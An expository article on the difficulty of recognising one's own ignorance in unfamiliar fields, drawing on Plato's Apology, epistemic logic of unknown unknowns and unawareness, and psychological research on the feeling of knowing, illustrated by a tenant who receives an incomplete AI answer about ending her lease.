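# Sokol's paradox and the difficulty of recognising one's own ignorance in unfamiliar fields

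## What the claim says

Sokol's paradox is the claim that it is harder to recognise what one does not know than what one does know, especially in a field one has never studied. The name has no traceable published source, and the idea is much older than the name. It is separate from the hoax by the physicist Alan Sokal. Philosophers discuss the claim as a problem about knowledge of one's own ignorance, while psychologists approach it through metacognition, which is judgement about one's own knowledge, memory or performance. The claim also matters in practice because people now ask AI systems about law, medicine and other subjects in which they could not check the answers themselves.

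Suppose a tenant with no legal training asks an AI system whether she can leave her flat before her lease ends. She gets a fluent, well-organised answer: yes, her lease allows it, and she should settle any unpaid rent, clean the flat and return the keys. But the law where she lives also requires two months' written notice, and a tenant who leaves without giving it owes rent for those two months. The answer omits this rule, though every sentence in it is true. The tenant does not know that a notice rule exists, so she sees no reason to look further.

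### Three readings

On its narrowest reading, the claim is that people find it hard to notice that they lack a particular answer. The tenant does not know how much notice she must give, and she is unaware of this because the question never comes up. Her knowledge is easier to detect. If a friend asks what rent she pays, she can give the figure, which is some evidence that she knows it. Nothing similar alerts her to her ignorance of the notice rule. The difference shrinks once somebody asks her about the rule, since she would probably reply at once that she has no idea. The difficulty therefore lies mostly with questions that nobody asks and questions to which a person already has a wrong answer.

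On a broader reading, the claim is that people find it hard to see how much of a subject they have missed. A tenant can learn about the notice rule without learning whether two or twenty more rules apply to her. *Socratic Ignorance, Intellectual Humility and Intellectual Autonomy*, a philosophical paper on Plato, separates ignorance of a subject from ignorance of single facts for this reason. A person can be aware that she lacks various truths without being able to identify any of them. The paper also treats ignorance of a subject as comparative, meaning that the ignorant person lacks much of what an expert has. To judge how much she is missing, the tenant would therefore need some idea of what a housing lawyer knows.

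Rescher (2009), in *The Reach of Ignorance*, goes further and calls ignorance immeasurable, because nobody can know the extent of the unknown. This is plausible for things that no human being knows, but too strong for the tenant, whose gap a lawyer could describe fairly well. Hansson, Buratti and Allwood (2017), in *Experts' and Novices' Perception of Ignorance and Knowledge in Different Research Disciplines*, point out that unidentified gaps in knowledge can lead to decisions that leave out relevant factors. They compared experts with novices. For this claim, a novice is anyone without training in the field in question, even if they are an expert in another.

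The claim can also mean that it is hard to judge an adviser, whether a person or another source, in a field one does not know. The tenant has to decide whether the AI system's answer is good enough to act on, and she would face the same decision with a solicitor or a well-meaning neighbour. To judge whether the answer is complete, she needs the legal knowledge she lacks. Plato raised the same difficulty about telling doctors from impostors in his dialogue *Charmides*. The tenant asked because she knew she was a novice, but knowing this did not help her judge the reply.

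Evidence for one reading may not support the others. Someone might be good at identifying which quiz questions she cannot answer but very bad at estimating how large the subject is. The Dunning-Kruger effect is the finding that the lowest scorers on a test overestimate their performance the most. It comes from studies in which people rate their performance on questions an experimenter has given them, so the data cannot include questions that nobody involved thought of.

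### Known unknowns and unknown unknowns

First-order ignorance is not knowing the answer to a question, and second-order ignorance is not knowing that one does not know it. Before the tenant typed anything, she knew that she did not know whether she could leave early, so her ignorance of that was only first-order. She had both kinds of ignorance about the notice period.

A known unknown is a question that a person knows they cannot answer. An unknown unknown is something a person does not know and is unaware of not knowing, often because the question has never occurred to them. Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, made both phrases famous at a news briefing on 12 February 2002. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* discusses his remarks alongside the case of a teacher who announces a surprise test. A student who misses the announcement is as ignorant of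 the date as her classmates, but they know a test is coming and can prepare.

The philosopher of science Torsten Wilholt draws the same line between "conscious" and "opaque" ignorance. Building on earlier work by Sylvain Bromberger, Wilholt (2020), in *On Knowing What One Does Not Know*, lists five conditions that a person must meet to be consciously ignorant with regard to a question:

1. She is aware of the question and can at least understand it.
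2. She does not know a correct answer to it.
3. The question has a correct answer.
4. She believes that she does not know a correct answer.
5. She believes that the question has a correct answer.

The third condition excludes questions that rest on a mistake, such as why yellow bile causes warm diseases. Columbus illustrates the fourth. He asked how far Japan was from the Canary Islands and did not know, but he thought he had the distance roughly right. The true distance was almost five times his estimate. Newton fails the fifth on how light waves travel, because he thought the question had no answer.

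On the notice period, the tenant fails the first condition, but only mildly, because she would understand the question if anyone asked it. A single remark from a friend would turn her unknown unknown into a known unknown. Wilholt's example of a deeper failure is Stone Age people's ignorance of how cloud formation affects the world's climate, a question they presumably could not have understood.

She met all five conditions for her original question, whether she could end the lease early, until she read the answer. The answer was "yes, with two months' written notice", but she took away a plain "yes" and now believes that she knows, so she fails the fourth condition, as Columbus did. Reading the answer has turned a known unknown into an unknown unknown, and she is worse placed than before in that she no longer has a reason to keep asking.

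*Socratic Ignorance, Intellectual Humility and Intellectual Autonomy* treats this loss as the real harm. Nobody can master every specialised subject, so first-order ignorance is unavoidable, but it does little damage as long as people recognise it and turn to someone who knows. A person under the illusion of knowing does not ask anyone. The paper adds that people must also be able to tell good sources from bad ones, which matters for the tenant.

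### Socrates in the *Apology*

The best-known early statement of the idea is in Plato's *Apology*, the speech in which Socrates defends himself before an Athenian court, which Harold North Fowler translated in *Plato in Twelve Volumes, Vol. 1* (1914). Socrates says that his friend Chaerephon asked the oracle at Delphi whether anyone was wiser than Socrates, and that the oracle answered that no one was. This puzzled Socrates, who did not think himself wise. He set out to refute the oracle by finding a wiser man, and began with a public figure who had a reputation for wisdom. Socrates found that the man thought himself wise but was not. He concluded that neither of them knew "anything fine and good", but that he himself had a small advantage: "what I do not know I do not think I know either" (21d).

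Socrates went on to the poets and then to the craftsmen, who come closest to the part of the claim about unfamiliar fields. He found that the craftsmen knew many fine things that he did not. But because each practised his own craft well, each thought himself very wise in other, more important matters too. Later in the speech, Socrates finds the same error in people who fear death. They think they know that death is an evil, which nobody knows, and Plato has him call this sort of assumption "the most reprehensible form of ignorance".

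Many people know the passage through the slogan "I know that I know nothing". That sentence appears nowhere in Plato, though Cicero and, much later, Diogenes Laertius attributed versions of it to Socrates. The slogan raises a separate, logical puzzle. Suppose that someone knows that she knows nothing. Whatever a person knows is true, so she knows nothing. Then she does not know that she knows nothing, which contradicts the supposition. Pessin (2012), in *Why is the socratic paradox called a paradox?*, explains that the slogan is called a paradox because it pushes one to accept and to reject the same proposition. Peter Lipton suggested a consistent version, "All I know is that I know nothing else", in an online exchange between four philosophers, including Lipton, Gentzler and George (2005). Rescher's remedy is to claim less, since nobody can know that they know nothing, but anyone can safely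 claim that there are some things they do not know.

Socrates did not need either remedy, because he never professed total ignorance. *Socrates' Disavowal of Knowledge* (1987) counts nine claims to knowledge in the *Apology* alone, including that he is making himself hated and that doing injustice is evil. Gregory Vlastos had tried to reconcile these claims with the professions of ignorance by giving "know" two senses. On his reading, Socrates denied having certain knowledge and claimed only the fallible kind that survives cross-examination. The 1987 article replies that Socrates could have expressed doubt more simply by saying that he thought he knew, since Plato's dialogues already distinguish knowing from knowing that one knows. It also points out that the denial at *Apology* 21d covers only "the fine and the good", meaning moral matters.

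A harder objection came from Alexander George in the exchange with Lipton. If Socrates is wiser than the public man, he presumably knows something the man does not, namely that he himself knows nothing worthwhile. But that seems worth knowing. Jyl Gentzler answered that one person can be wiser than another without knowing more. The Athenians' belief that they already knew how to live kept them from thinking further about it, and Socrates, who lacked that belief, was closer to finding out. George doubted this answer too, because there are infinitely many things that each of us doesn't claim to know, so merely not claiming knowledge seems too easy to make anyone wise.

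George's doubt shows that the passage is limited as a statement of Sokol's paradox. The tenant does not know the notice period, and she does not think she knows it, because she has never thought about it. She satisfies Socrates' formula on that question but is still unaware of her ignorance. Not thinking that one knows is a weaker condition than knowing that one does not know. Socrates met the stronger condition on the matters he cared about because he had raised the questions himself and found that he could not answer them.

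### In what sense it is a paradox

Philosophers commonly define a paradox as a set of statements that are each plausible but cannot all be true. The claim about ignorance does not fit this definition, because there is no contradiction in people lacking knowledge and often failing to notice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes even the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a prize behind one of three doors that has fooled some scholars, as a cognitive illusion rather than a paradox, because experts have always agreed on the solution. By that standard, "Sokol's paradox" uses the word loosely.

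This can be called a paradox because the tenant needs the missing knowledge to recognise that it is missing. To see that the answer leaves out a notice rule, she would have to know that there is such a rule, and if she knew that, she would not have had the gap.

If the circle held strictly, people could see a gap in their knowledge only by already knowing what fills it, and nobody could ever ask a real question. In Plato's *Meno*, the title character raises this problem when he asks how anyone can inquire into a thing while wholly ignorant of what it is. Wilholt avoids it by treating the ignorance that people are aware of as a set of questions instead of a set of unknown truths. The tenant can recognise her ignorance by asking how long her notice period is, without knowing that the answer is two months. To arrive at that question, she needs some more general knowledge, such as that leases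 usually come with rules about notice.

The less of this neighbouring knowledge a person has, the tighter the circle is. The MIT Press Reader's *Plato's Cave and the Stubborn Persistence of Ignorance* uses old cars as an example. Someone who knows about old cars, but not how many carburettors a Singer has, can say in advance that the answer will be something like "one" or "two", not "red". Someone who has never heard of the Singer but knows a few other makers can still describe, less precisely, what learning about a new one would involve. i2Insights' *How can we know unknown unknowns?* says more generally that scanty knowledge limits how accurately people assess their own ignorance, and that expertise makes them more aware of it. A field one has never studied is the extreme case, because there one has the least knowledge from which to build a question. The tenant can be quite sure that housing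 law contains rules she has never heard of and still not know that one of them is about notice.

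## The logic of knowing that one does not know

### An argument from completeness

The tenant could tell that she knew her rent because she could give the figure, whereas nothing told her that the notice rule was missing. This difference suggests an argument for Sokol's paradox:

1. To recognise that she knows the answer to a question, a person has to produce an answer and check it. One success is enough.
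2. To recognise that something is missing from what she knows, she needs some view of what lies beyond the answers she can produce.
3. Such a view requires a standard of completeness, meaning at least a rough idea of what a full answer would contain.
4. People acquire that standard by learning the field, which a novice has not done.

If this is right, a novice can recognise some of what she knows about a field but cannot recognise what she is missing. Similarly, a person searching a drawer for a key can stop once she finds it, but to be sure that the key is missing, she must search the whole drawer and know that there is no other drawer.

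The first premise is easy to accept too quickly. Columbus could also produce an answer, so producing one is weak evidence of knowledge until one has checked it. The tenant can check her rent against a bank statement, but she has no similar way to check her belief that she may leave without notice. Knowledge is therefore also hard to recognise in an unfamiliar field, and the argument supports a smaller difference than it first seems to.

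The fourth premise has exceptions, because a standard of completeness can come from outside the person. A tax form has a box for every figure it requires, so someone who knows nothing about tax can see which figures she lacks. A checklist for ending a lease would have done the same for the tenant, although she would have had to trust that the checklist was complete.

### Positive and negative introspection

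Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, gives a more exact version of the question. It treats "she knows that" as an operator, K. If p stands for "the rent is 900 pounds", then Kp means that she knows the rent is 900 pounds, and ¬Kp means that she does not know this. KKp means that she knows that she knows it. Two principles describe what a person knows about her own knowledge:

- Positive introspection (Kp → KKp): if she knows that p, she knows that she knows it.
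- Negative introspection (¬Kp → K¬Kp): if she does not know that p, she knows that she does not know it.

If both principles held, everyone would always know where her knowledge stopped, and there would be no second-order ignorance.

Negative introspection fails for anyone with a confident false belief. Let p be the proposition that the tenant can leave at once and owe nothing more, which she concluded from the AI system's answer.

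1. p is false, and nobody can know a falsehood, so ¬Kp.
2. Negative introspection then gives K¬Kp, so she knows that she does not know p.
3. Whoever knows something believes it, so she believes that she does not know p.
4. But she is confident that p, so she also believes that she knows it.

She would therefore have to believe both that she knows p and that she does not. People who are confident but mistaken do not normally hold such contradictory beliefs, so negative introspection is false. Step 4 assumes that a confident person thinks she knows. Some do not (a gambler may feel sure that a horse will win without claiming to know it), but a single case where the assumption holds is enough to refute the principle.

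Philosophers also dispute positive introspection, though it looks safer. In Timothy Williamson's well-known argument against it, a woman looks at a distant tree and cannot judge its height to the inch. If the tree is 601 inches tall, she does not know that it is not 600 inches tall, and the same holds for any two neighbouring heights. She knows this about her eyesight, and she also knows that the tree is not 0 inches tall. By positive introspection, she knows that she knows it. But if the tree were 1 inch tall, she would not know that it was not 0 inches tall, so she can deduce that it is not 1 inch tall. The same reasoning then excludes 2 inches, 3 inches and so on, until she "knows" that the tree is not its actual height. Williamson blames positive introspection for this result. A defender could instead deny that people know everything they can deduce, or that she knows the limits of her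 eyesight so exactly.

Goldstein and Hawthorne's *KK is Wrong Because We Say So* uses a simpler case. Dudley says that he knows he has hands but does not "100-know" it, where 100-knowing something means knowing that one knows it, and so on through a hundred levels. Dudley believes what he says and never believes anything he knows to be false, so he does not know that he 100-knows that he has hands. Under positive introspection, anyone who knows that he has hands knows it at every level. A defender of the principle must therefore say either that Dudley does not know he has hands or that one of the assumptions about him is wrong. One reply is that Dudley holds one set of beliefs in the philosophy classroom and another outside it. Goldstein and Hawthorne answer that the principle would still have to hold inside the classroom, where someone may say that he has hands while giving this as an example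 of something he does not 100-know. Defenders still have a reason to keep the principle, because it would explain why "I have hands, but I don't know that I know I have hands" sounds so strange.

Positive introspection may also fail in everyday cases. A quiz contestant gives the right answer, which she learned at school, but thinks she is guessing. If she knew the answer, she did not know that she knew it. So people can fail to recognise their knowledge as well as their ignorance. Still, any confident mistake refutes negative introspection, while the cases against positive introspection depend on disputed views about what counts as knowing. This difference gives the claim some support in principle, but it does not show how often either failure happens.

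### Why nobody can identify her own unknown unknowns

A person is ignorant of whether p, written Ip, when she knows neither p nor its negation. Fan (2025), in *Axiomatizing Rumsfeld Ignorance*, calls this the logical view of ignorance. On one rival view, being ignorant of p means only not knowing that p, and on another it means only having no true belief that p. On the logical view, second-order ignorance is Ip ∧ ¬KIp, which means that she does not know whether p and does not know that she does not know.

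Suppose someone knew that p was an unknown unknown for her, so that K(Ip ∧ ¬KIp). Anyone who knows that two things are both true knows each of them, so she knows the first part, which gives KIp. She also knows the second part, ¬KIp, which must be true because people can know only what is true. KIp and ¬KIp contradict each other, so no one can know of a particular proposition that it is an unknown unknown for her.

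The proof uses neither introspection principle. It is a special case of a result by the logicians Alonzo Church and Frederic Fitch, who showed that nobody can know both that a particular statement is true and that she does not know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "I am a poet but I do not know it" and calls such statements blindspots. They are blindspots only for a particular person at a particular time. A housing lawyer can know that the tenant has never thought about notice. If he tells her so, she realises that she does not know the rule, and what he said stops being true. Afterwards she can truthfully say that she had not known that she did not know.

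The proof concerns a proposition that the person can pick out, so she can still know that she has some blindspot or other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the number of stars, which is either even or odd. A person who has no belief about which it is can still be sure that one of the two answers is a truth she does not believe. Similarly, the tenant can be sure that housing law contains rules she has never heard of.

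*Ignorance of ignorance* (Fine 2017) shows that this way out is more limited than it seems. Its main results concern the logic S4, which includes positive introspection but not negative introspection. Fine uses "Rumsfeld ignorance" for being ignorant whether p without knowing that one is (Ip ∧ ¬KIp), and compares it with not knowing whether one is ignorant whether p (IIp). In S4 these two states always occur together, and nobody can know that she is in either. Someone in the state IIp also cannot know that she is not in it, because that would be false. She is therefore ignorant whether she is in it, and the same reasoning applies at every higher level. For any given p, there are thus only three possibilities: she knows whether p, she does not know and is aware of it, or she is ignorant at every level.

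Fan objects that some of Fine's results are trivial to prove, not that they are wrong. The state Ip ∧ ¬KIp can be defined using I alone, and some of the links between the two states then follow almost at once. Fan attributes this to the use of one notion of knowledge throughout and builds a logic in which the notions of knowledge can differ.

Fine observes that a person with any second-order ignorance cannot know that a list of what she knows is complete. This is a problem for the argument from completeness, according to which she could list everything she knows and then see that she does not know whatever is missing from it.

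Fine also considers whole subjects, represented as finite lists of propositions. In S4, a person cannot know even that at least one item on such a list is an unknown unknown for her. Suppose the list consists of ten yes-or-no questions about housing law. Consider every situation compatible with what the tenant knows, including those in which her own state of mind is different. By positive introspection, she can answer at least as many questions in each of these situations as she can now. Choose one in which she can answer as many as possible. There she would know exactly which questions were still open, because no situation compatible with her knowledge there would leave fewer open. She would then have no unknown unknowns on the list, and for all she actually knows, she is in that situation.

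The tenant nevertheless seems to know that she has unknown unknowns about housing law. One explanation is that positive introspection is false. Without it, as Fine shows, it is consistent for a person to know that she is in the state IIp. The quiz contestant may well know that she is unsure whether she knows. Another is that the proof needs a finite list, and "everything there is to know about housing law" may not be one. Both explanations are reasonable. Positive introspection makes it easier to recognise knowledge but harder to recognise ignorance.

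### When the question itself is missing

In the cases so far, the person could understand p and think about it. The tenant had never thought about notice, a condition economists call unawareness. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, describe a man who signs a contract to have a house built and does not foresee that city regulations might forbid the driveway he wants. It would be absurd to say he knows that he does not know about the regulations. Any model of unawareness must therefore drop negative introspection, and earlier economists had hoped that dropping it would be enough to model unawareness.

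Dekel and colleagues use a story about Sherlock Holmes to show a problem with modelling unawareness as a lack of knowledge. The dog would have barked at a human intruder, and the cat would have howled at a strange dog. Holmes hears neither and concludes that nobody came. Watson also hears neither but draws no conclusion, so he still thinks a human, a dog or nobody could have come. He does not know that there was a human intruder, and he does not know that he does not know it, so he seems unaware of the possibility. But if unawareness means lacking such knowledge at every level, the model implies that Watson is unaware of a human intruder and yet aware of being unaware of one, which makes no sense.

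In a standard model of this kind, a state is a complete description of one way the world might be, and an event is a set of states. K(E) is the set of states in which the person knows that event E has happened, and U(E) is the set in which she is unaware of E. Dekel and colleagues require three conditions:

- Plausibility: if she is unaware of E, she does not know E, and she does not know that she does not know it. In symbols, U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E).
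- KU introspection: she never knows that she is unaware of E. In symbols, KU(E) = ∅.
- AU introspection: if she is unaware of E, she is also unaware of being unaware of E. In symbols, U(E) ⊆ UU(E).

They then add necessitation, the common assumption that people know whatever is true in every state, such as "either it rains or it does not". Together these four assumptions imply that nobody is ever unaware of anything.

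The proof begins by supposing that the tenant is unaware of E. By AU introspection, she is unaware of her own unawareness of E. By plausibility, she does not know that she does not know about this unawareness. But by KU introspection she never knows about it, so "she does not know about it" is true in every state. She therefore does not know something that is true in every state, which necessitation rules out.

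Weaker assumptions about reasoning do not help much. If people know whatever follows from what they know, then a person who is unaware of even one thing knows nothing. Dekel and colleagues also try assuming only that a person aware of a proposition knows trivial truths about it, such as that it implies itself. Anyone unaware of one thing is then unaware of everything and knows nothing. The tenant knows her rent but is unaware of the notice rule, so none of these models can describe her.

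They attribute the trouble to using the same states to describe both the world and the person's view of it. They suggest giving the person her own, less detailed states, in which a proposition she is unaware of is neither true nor false. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) develops a model for several people that allows for unawareness while keeping strong principles about knowledge. It uses many spaces of states, some with a richer vocabulary than others. In such a model, the lawyer's states specify the rent and the notice period, while the tenant's specify only the rent, so the tenant does not even assume that there is no notice rule.

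Others defend the standard model. *On the state-space model of unawareness* (Rathke, 2023) argues that an unaware person violates necessitation anyway, so one should revise that assumption and keep the rest of the model. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) distinguishes three notions of awareness and argues that standard models may fail for one but can represent the other two. Whoever is right, the theorem does not show that unawareness is impossible or that people cannot know they are unaware of something. Dekel and colleagues think it quite plausible that Watson knows there is something he is unaware of, as long as he does not know exactly what it is.

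### Looking for what one cannot specify

This brings back Meno's question of how anyone can inquire into what she cannot specify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it as a dilemma. If a person knows the answer, she learns nothing by asking, and if she does not know it, she cannot recognise the right answer. The encyclopedia recommends partial knowledge as the solution. A six-year-old who knows only the first letter of a word gets little help from a spelling dictionary. A ten-year-old knows enough of the spelling to find the word, and also knows that if the dictionary spells it a certain way, that spelling is correct. Similarly, the tenant knows that if the statute specifies two months, her notice period is two months.

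That works once she has thought of notice. Until then, even if she has never heard of notice, she can ask a question broad enough to cover the rule, such as "What must a tenant do before moving out early?" Meno's paradox therefore does not stop her from inquiring. Her difficulty is judging afterwards whether the reply is complete.

### Obvious ignorance and double counting

Much ignorance is obvious. Most people can say at once that they do not know a given stranger's telephone number. Wilholt gives the example of the number of pebbles on the roof of the main building of Bielefeld University, and adds that conscious ignorance may even be infinite, because anyone can ask of infinitely many numbers whether they are prime. Nobody needs to survey a field to notice such gaps. People know roughly how one learns a telephone number, and they know they never heard or looked up this one. Experiments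 have also found that people can give some "don't know" answers very quickly.

This objection defeats the claim for many questions that a person is facing. Dekel and colleagues make a related point: a doctor who practised long before anyone had heard of AIDS would still have known, if asked what AIDS was, that she did not know. The premise that recognising ignorance requires a view of what lies beyond one's answers is therefore plausible only for gaps that no question has pointed out.

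Someone who confidently gives a wrong answer thinks she knows something that she does not. She has failed to recognise her ignorance, but one could equally say that she has misjudged what she knows. Since both descriptions fit the same error, it does not show whether ignorance is harder to recognise than knowledge. To find out, one would have to compare it with the opposite error, in which a person knows something but thinks that she does not.

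Take an invented example in which a woman faces 100 questions and judges for each whether she knows the answer.

| | She knows the answer | She does not know it |
|---|---|---|
| She thinks she knows | 56 | 14 |
| She thinks she does not know | 4 | 26 |

Suppose a person is asked 100 questions, knows the answers to 60, and says for each question whether she knows the answer. She wrongly says that she does not know 4 of the 60 answers she knows (about 7 per cent), and wrongly says that she knows 14 of the 40 she does not know (35 per cent). By this measure, her ignorance is much harder for her to recognise than her knowledge. But she is right in 56 of the 70 cases where she says she knows (80 per cent), and in 26 of the 30 where she says she does not (about 87 per cent). By this second measure, her judgements of ignorance are more reliable. A more timid person could show the opposite pattern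 on both measures. Logic cannot supply the real figures, which have to come from experiments and measures of confidence.

No such table can include questions that never come up. A person also knows many things that she has never thought about, but if the tenant thinks about her lease, she will probably recall more of what she knows about it. She is much less likely to think of the question about notice, because she has never come across the rule.

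## How people notice that they do not know something

### Fast "don't know" answers

Kolers and Palef (1976), in *Knowing Not*, and Glucksberg and McCloskey (1981), in *Decisions about Ignorance*, found that people can say "I don't know" very fast. People would be slow to say it if they first had to search through everything they know. This finding counts against Sokol's paradox, at least for questions that somebody has asked.

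In *A database of general knowledge question performance in older adults*, Coane and Umanath (2021) put 421 questions on subjects such as history, sport and science to about 245 older adults in the US, each of whom received one of four sets. Participants could give an answer, enter "DK" for "don't know" or enter "DR" for "don't remember".

| Response | Share of responses | Average time |
|---|---|---|
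| Right answer | 33% | 17.8 seconds |
| Wrong answer | 20% | 18.4 seconds |
| "Don't remember" | 11% | 18.1 seconds |
| "Don't know" | 36% | 11.4 seconds |

Typing two letters takes less time than typing a name, but this cannot fully explain why "don't know" answers were faster, because "don't remember" also took two letters and was as slow as a full answer. Participants apparently searched their memories for longer before saying that they could not remember than before saying that they did not know. When they did not give the right answer, they admitted not having it about 70 per cent of the time. Otherwise they gave a wrong answer. Some of these were probably guesses, but nobody asked participants how sure they were.

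Glucksberg and McCloskey explained fast "don't know" answers with a two-stage account. People first search their memory for anything relevant to the question. If they find nothing, they say at once that they do not know. If they find something, they evaluate whether it answers the question, so a "don't know" takes longer. In one experiment, participants learned statements, including some that a particular fact was unknown. They were later slower to say "don't know" about those facts than about facts that no statement had mentioned, presumably because they had a relevant statement to find and evaluate. Later experiments with short stories found the same difference in some conditions.

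Suppose someone asks the tenant how long a reindeer-herding licence lasts in Norway. Nothing comes to mind, so she says straight away that she has no idea. If they ask whether her landlord must repaint the flat between tenancies, she may remember a clause about decoration and something a flatmate once told her. She then has to decide whether these answer the question, which takes time, and she may decide wrongly. *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics* (Koriat and Levy-Sadot, 2001) reports earlier experiments in which researchers made a question more familiar to people who did not know the answer. Those people took longer to say "don't know" and more often claimed to know.

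In all these experiments, researchers give people the question, so the results cannot show whether people would have noticed what they did not know by themselves. Egré and Bonnay (2012), in *Metacognitive perspectives on unawareness and uncertainty*, relate the two-stage account to the difference between uncertainty about the correct answer and unawareness. They describe unawareness as lacking the concepts needed to put a possibility into words.

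### What the feeling of knowing is based on

Sometimes people cannot produce an answer but are convinced that they know it. Psychologists call this the feeling of knowing, and its most intense form is having a word on the tip of one's tongue. In 1965 the psychologist J. T. Hart introduced the usual way of testing whether the feeling is accurate:

1. Recall: the participant tries to answer a question from memory.
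2. Judge: if she fails, she estimates how likely she is to recognise the right answer in a list.
3. Recognise: she sees the right answer among several wrong ones and tries to pick it out.

If the feeling is accurate, she will recognise more of the answers she felt she knew than of the others. Studies with this method generally find that the feeling predicts recognition better than chance but far from perfectly. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) found that it also predicts how well people relearn an answer, and that people with a stronger feeling of knowing search longer before giving up. This fits the speed of "don't know" answers, since someone without the feeling has little reason to keep searching.

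Hart thought that people have an internal monitor that detects whether an item is in memory even when they cannot retrieve it. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares this monitor to the directory of a computer disk, which lists file names so that one can check whether a file exists without opening it. If the directory were reliable, a person could recognise that she did not know an answer as easily as that she did, because she would only have to check whether it was listed. Most researchers now think instead that people infer whether they know something from indirect cues, two of which have received the most attention.

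People judge whether they know an answer partly by how familiar the question looks. Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, trained people on multiplication problems such as 23 × 27. Before answering each problem, participants quickly judged whether they could retrieve the answer from memory or would have to work it out. The researchers separately varied how often people saw whole problems and how often they saw parts of them, to distinguish familiarity with the numbers from knowledge of the answer. Familiarity with the numbers predicted the judgements better. In related work, people who had practised 25 + 39 were more likely to think they knew 25 × 39, which they had never seen.

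Schwartz and Metcalfe, in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, found a similar separation between the feeling of knowing and recall, using pairs of words. Participants who had earlier rated the first word of a pair for pleasantness had a stronger feeling of knowing the second word, but they did not recall it more often. Generating the second word themselves, instead of just reading it, made participants more likely to recall it but did not strengthen their feeling of knowing it. The separation was not complete, because in a further experiment with general-information questions, exposure to the answer after a first attempt at recall also strengthened the feeling.

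The other cue is accessibility, which is how much comes to mind, and how easily, when a person searches for the answer. Koriat tested this with 30 students and 40 strings of four consonants, such as FKDR. The students saw each string for one second and then named the colours of printed words for 18 seconds, which made it hard to rehearse the letters. They then reported as many letters as they could remember, estimated from 0 to 100 their chance of recognising the string, and tried to pick it out of eight strings.

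| Letters reported | Average estimate | Strings recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 12% |
| 1 | 21 | 53% |
| 2 | 40 | 51% |
| 3 | 64 | 70% |
| 4 | 88 | 90% |

When nothing came to mind, the students expected to do badly and performed no better than chance, which was 12.5 per cent. When a single letter came to mind, they estimated their chance of recognising the string at about a fifth, but recognised over half of the strings. Here they failed to recognise what they knew, which is the opposite of the error that Sokol's paradox is about.

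The students' estimates rose with the number of letters they reported, whether or not the letters were right. Among trials with the same number of correct letters, Koriat found that each additional wrong letter generally raised the estimate but lowered the student's chance of recognising the string. In two trials, students confidently reported four wrong letters, repeating the string from the previous trial, and their estimates averaged 90. Two trials are little evidence on their own, but they show that a false feeling of knowing can be very strong.

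The students' feelings were still useful overall because 89 per cent of the letters they reported were correct, so the amount that came to mind was a good guide to how much they had learned. The scoring discouraged guessing, which probably raised that percentage. Students earned points for correct letters but nothing on a trial if they reported even one wrong letter.

Koriat also criticises the usual version of Hart's method, in which researchers ask about the feeling of knowing only after a participant has failed to give the right answer. A participant who is asked to name the small principality between France and Spain and says "Liechtenstein" learns from the follow-up question that she was wrong. Outside the laboratory nobody tells her, and she can notice whether she has an answer but not whether it is wrong. Consistent with this, earlier studies found that people have a stronger feeling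 of knowing after giving a wrong answer than after giving none.

### How partial familiarity misleads

Koriat and Levy-Sadot combine the two cues into a sequence, in which familiarity decides whether people search and accessibility then influences how much they think they know. A false feeling of knowing can arise as follows:

1. The person hears a question whose words are familiar.
2. The familiarity gives her a preliminary sense that she may know the answer, so she searches her memory. Had the words meant nothing to her, she would probably have stopped here and said "don't know".
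3. The search brings up related facts, names and half-remembered examples.
4. She cannot directly check whether these are right, so she relies on how many there are and how easily they came.
5. She concludes that she knows the answer, or takes one of the things that came to mind as the answer.

Their own experiments supported the sequence. The amount of information a question brought to mind affected the feeling of knowing mostly when the question was familiar. This pattern appeared only when participants judged after a delay, as one would expect if searching memory takes time.

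People can badly misjudge whether they know something. When researchers asked Israeli participants which US state Yale University is in, nobody gave the right answer, Connecticut, but 42 per cent gave a wrong one, naming at least nine different states between them. Even participants who gave no answer had too strong a feeling that they knew it. Yale is famous, and people who have heard of it also know the names of many US states, so they can think of many possible answers but have no way to choose between them.

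Psychologists call a question deceptive if it brings more wrong than right information to mind. In experiments by Koriat (1995), people who could not answer such questions had a strong feeling of knowing, and the stronger the feeling, the worse they were at recognising the right answer. On most questions, a stronger feeling went with better recognition, because most of what people remembered was right.

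This condition is much less likely to hold in a field one has never studied. A student who half remembers a string of letters has at least seen the string, but what the tenant half remembers about housing law may come from films, from a friend who rented in another country, or from the everyday meaning of a legal word, so there is no reason to expect 89 per cent of it to be correct. The experiments did not test this directly, since they used letter strings and general knowledge, but it follows from Koriat's explanation of why the feeling of knowing is usually accurate.

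Technical vocabulary can protect novices by alerting them that they do not understand something. A tenant who reads the word "estoppel" in a legal document will probably know at once that she does not understand it. English leases often promise "quiet enjoyment" of the property, which she may take to be a promise about noise, but the phrase means that the landlord will not interfere with her possession of the flat. She knows both words, and the wrong meaning comes to mind immediately, so she has no reason to look the phrase up.

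### "If it were true, I would have heard of it"

People also draw conclusions from what they fail to find in memory. In what Gentner and Collins call the lack-of-knowledge inference, a person assumes that she would know about something if it were true, and so concludes from not knowing about it that it is false. When they asked one man whether he had ever shaken hands with Richard Nixon, he was certain that he had not, because "it's not something that one would forget". He would have had less reason to be sure about a minor diplomat, since he could more easily have forgotten the handshake.

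Gentner and Collins (1981), in *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge*, gave 14 students short scenarios. In one, a niece remembers seeing an oriole and a starling but does not remember ever seeing a robin. The students rated how likely it was that she had seen one and forgotten, on a scale from -5 (certainly not) to +5 (certainly). Some scenarios described the character as knowing a lot about the subject and others as knowing very little. For comparison, the students also rated how likely such events were when the scenario did not mention anyone failing to remember them.

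The average rating was 1.26 when no failure to remember was mentioned, -0.10 when a novice could not remember the event, and -1.46 when an expert could not. The students thus took an expert's failure to remember as much stronger evidence against the event than a novice's. The drop was also larger for important or memorable things, such as a robin, than for less memorable ones, such as a wren. The experiment was small, and the students judged invented characters rather than their own memories.

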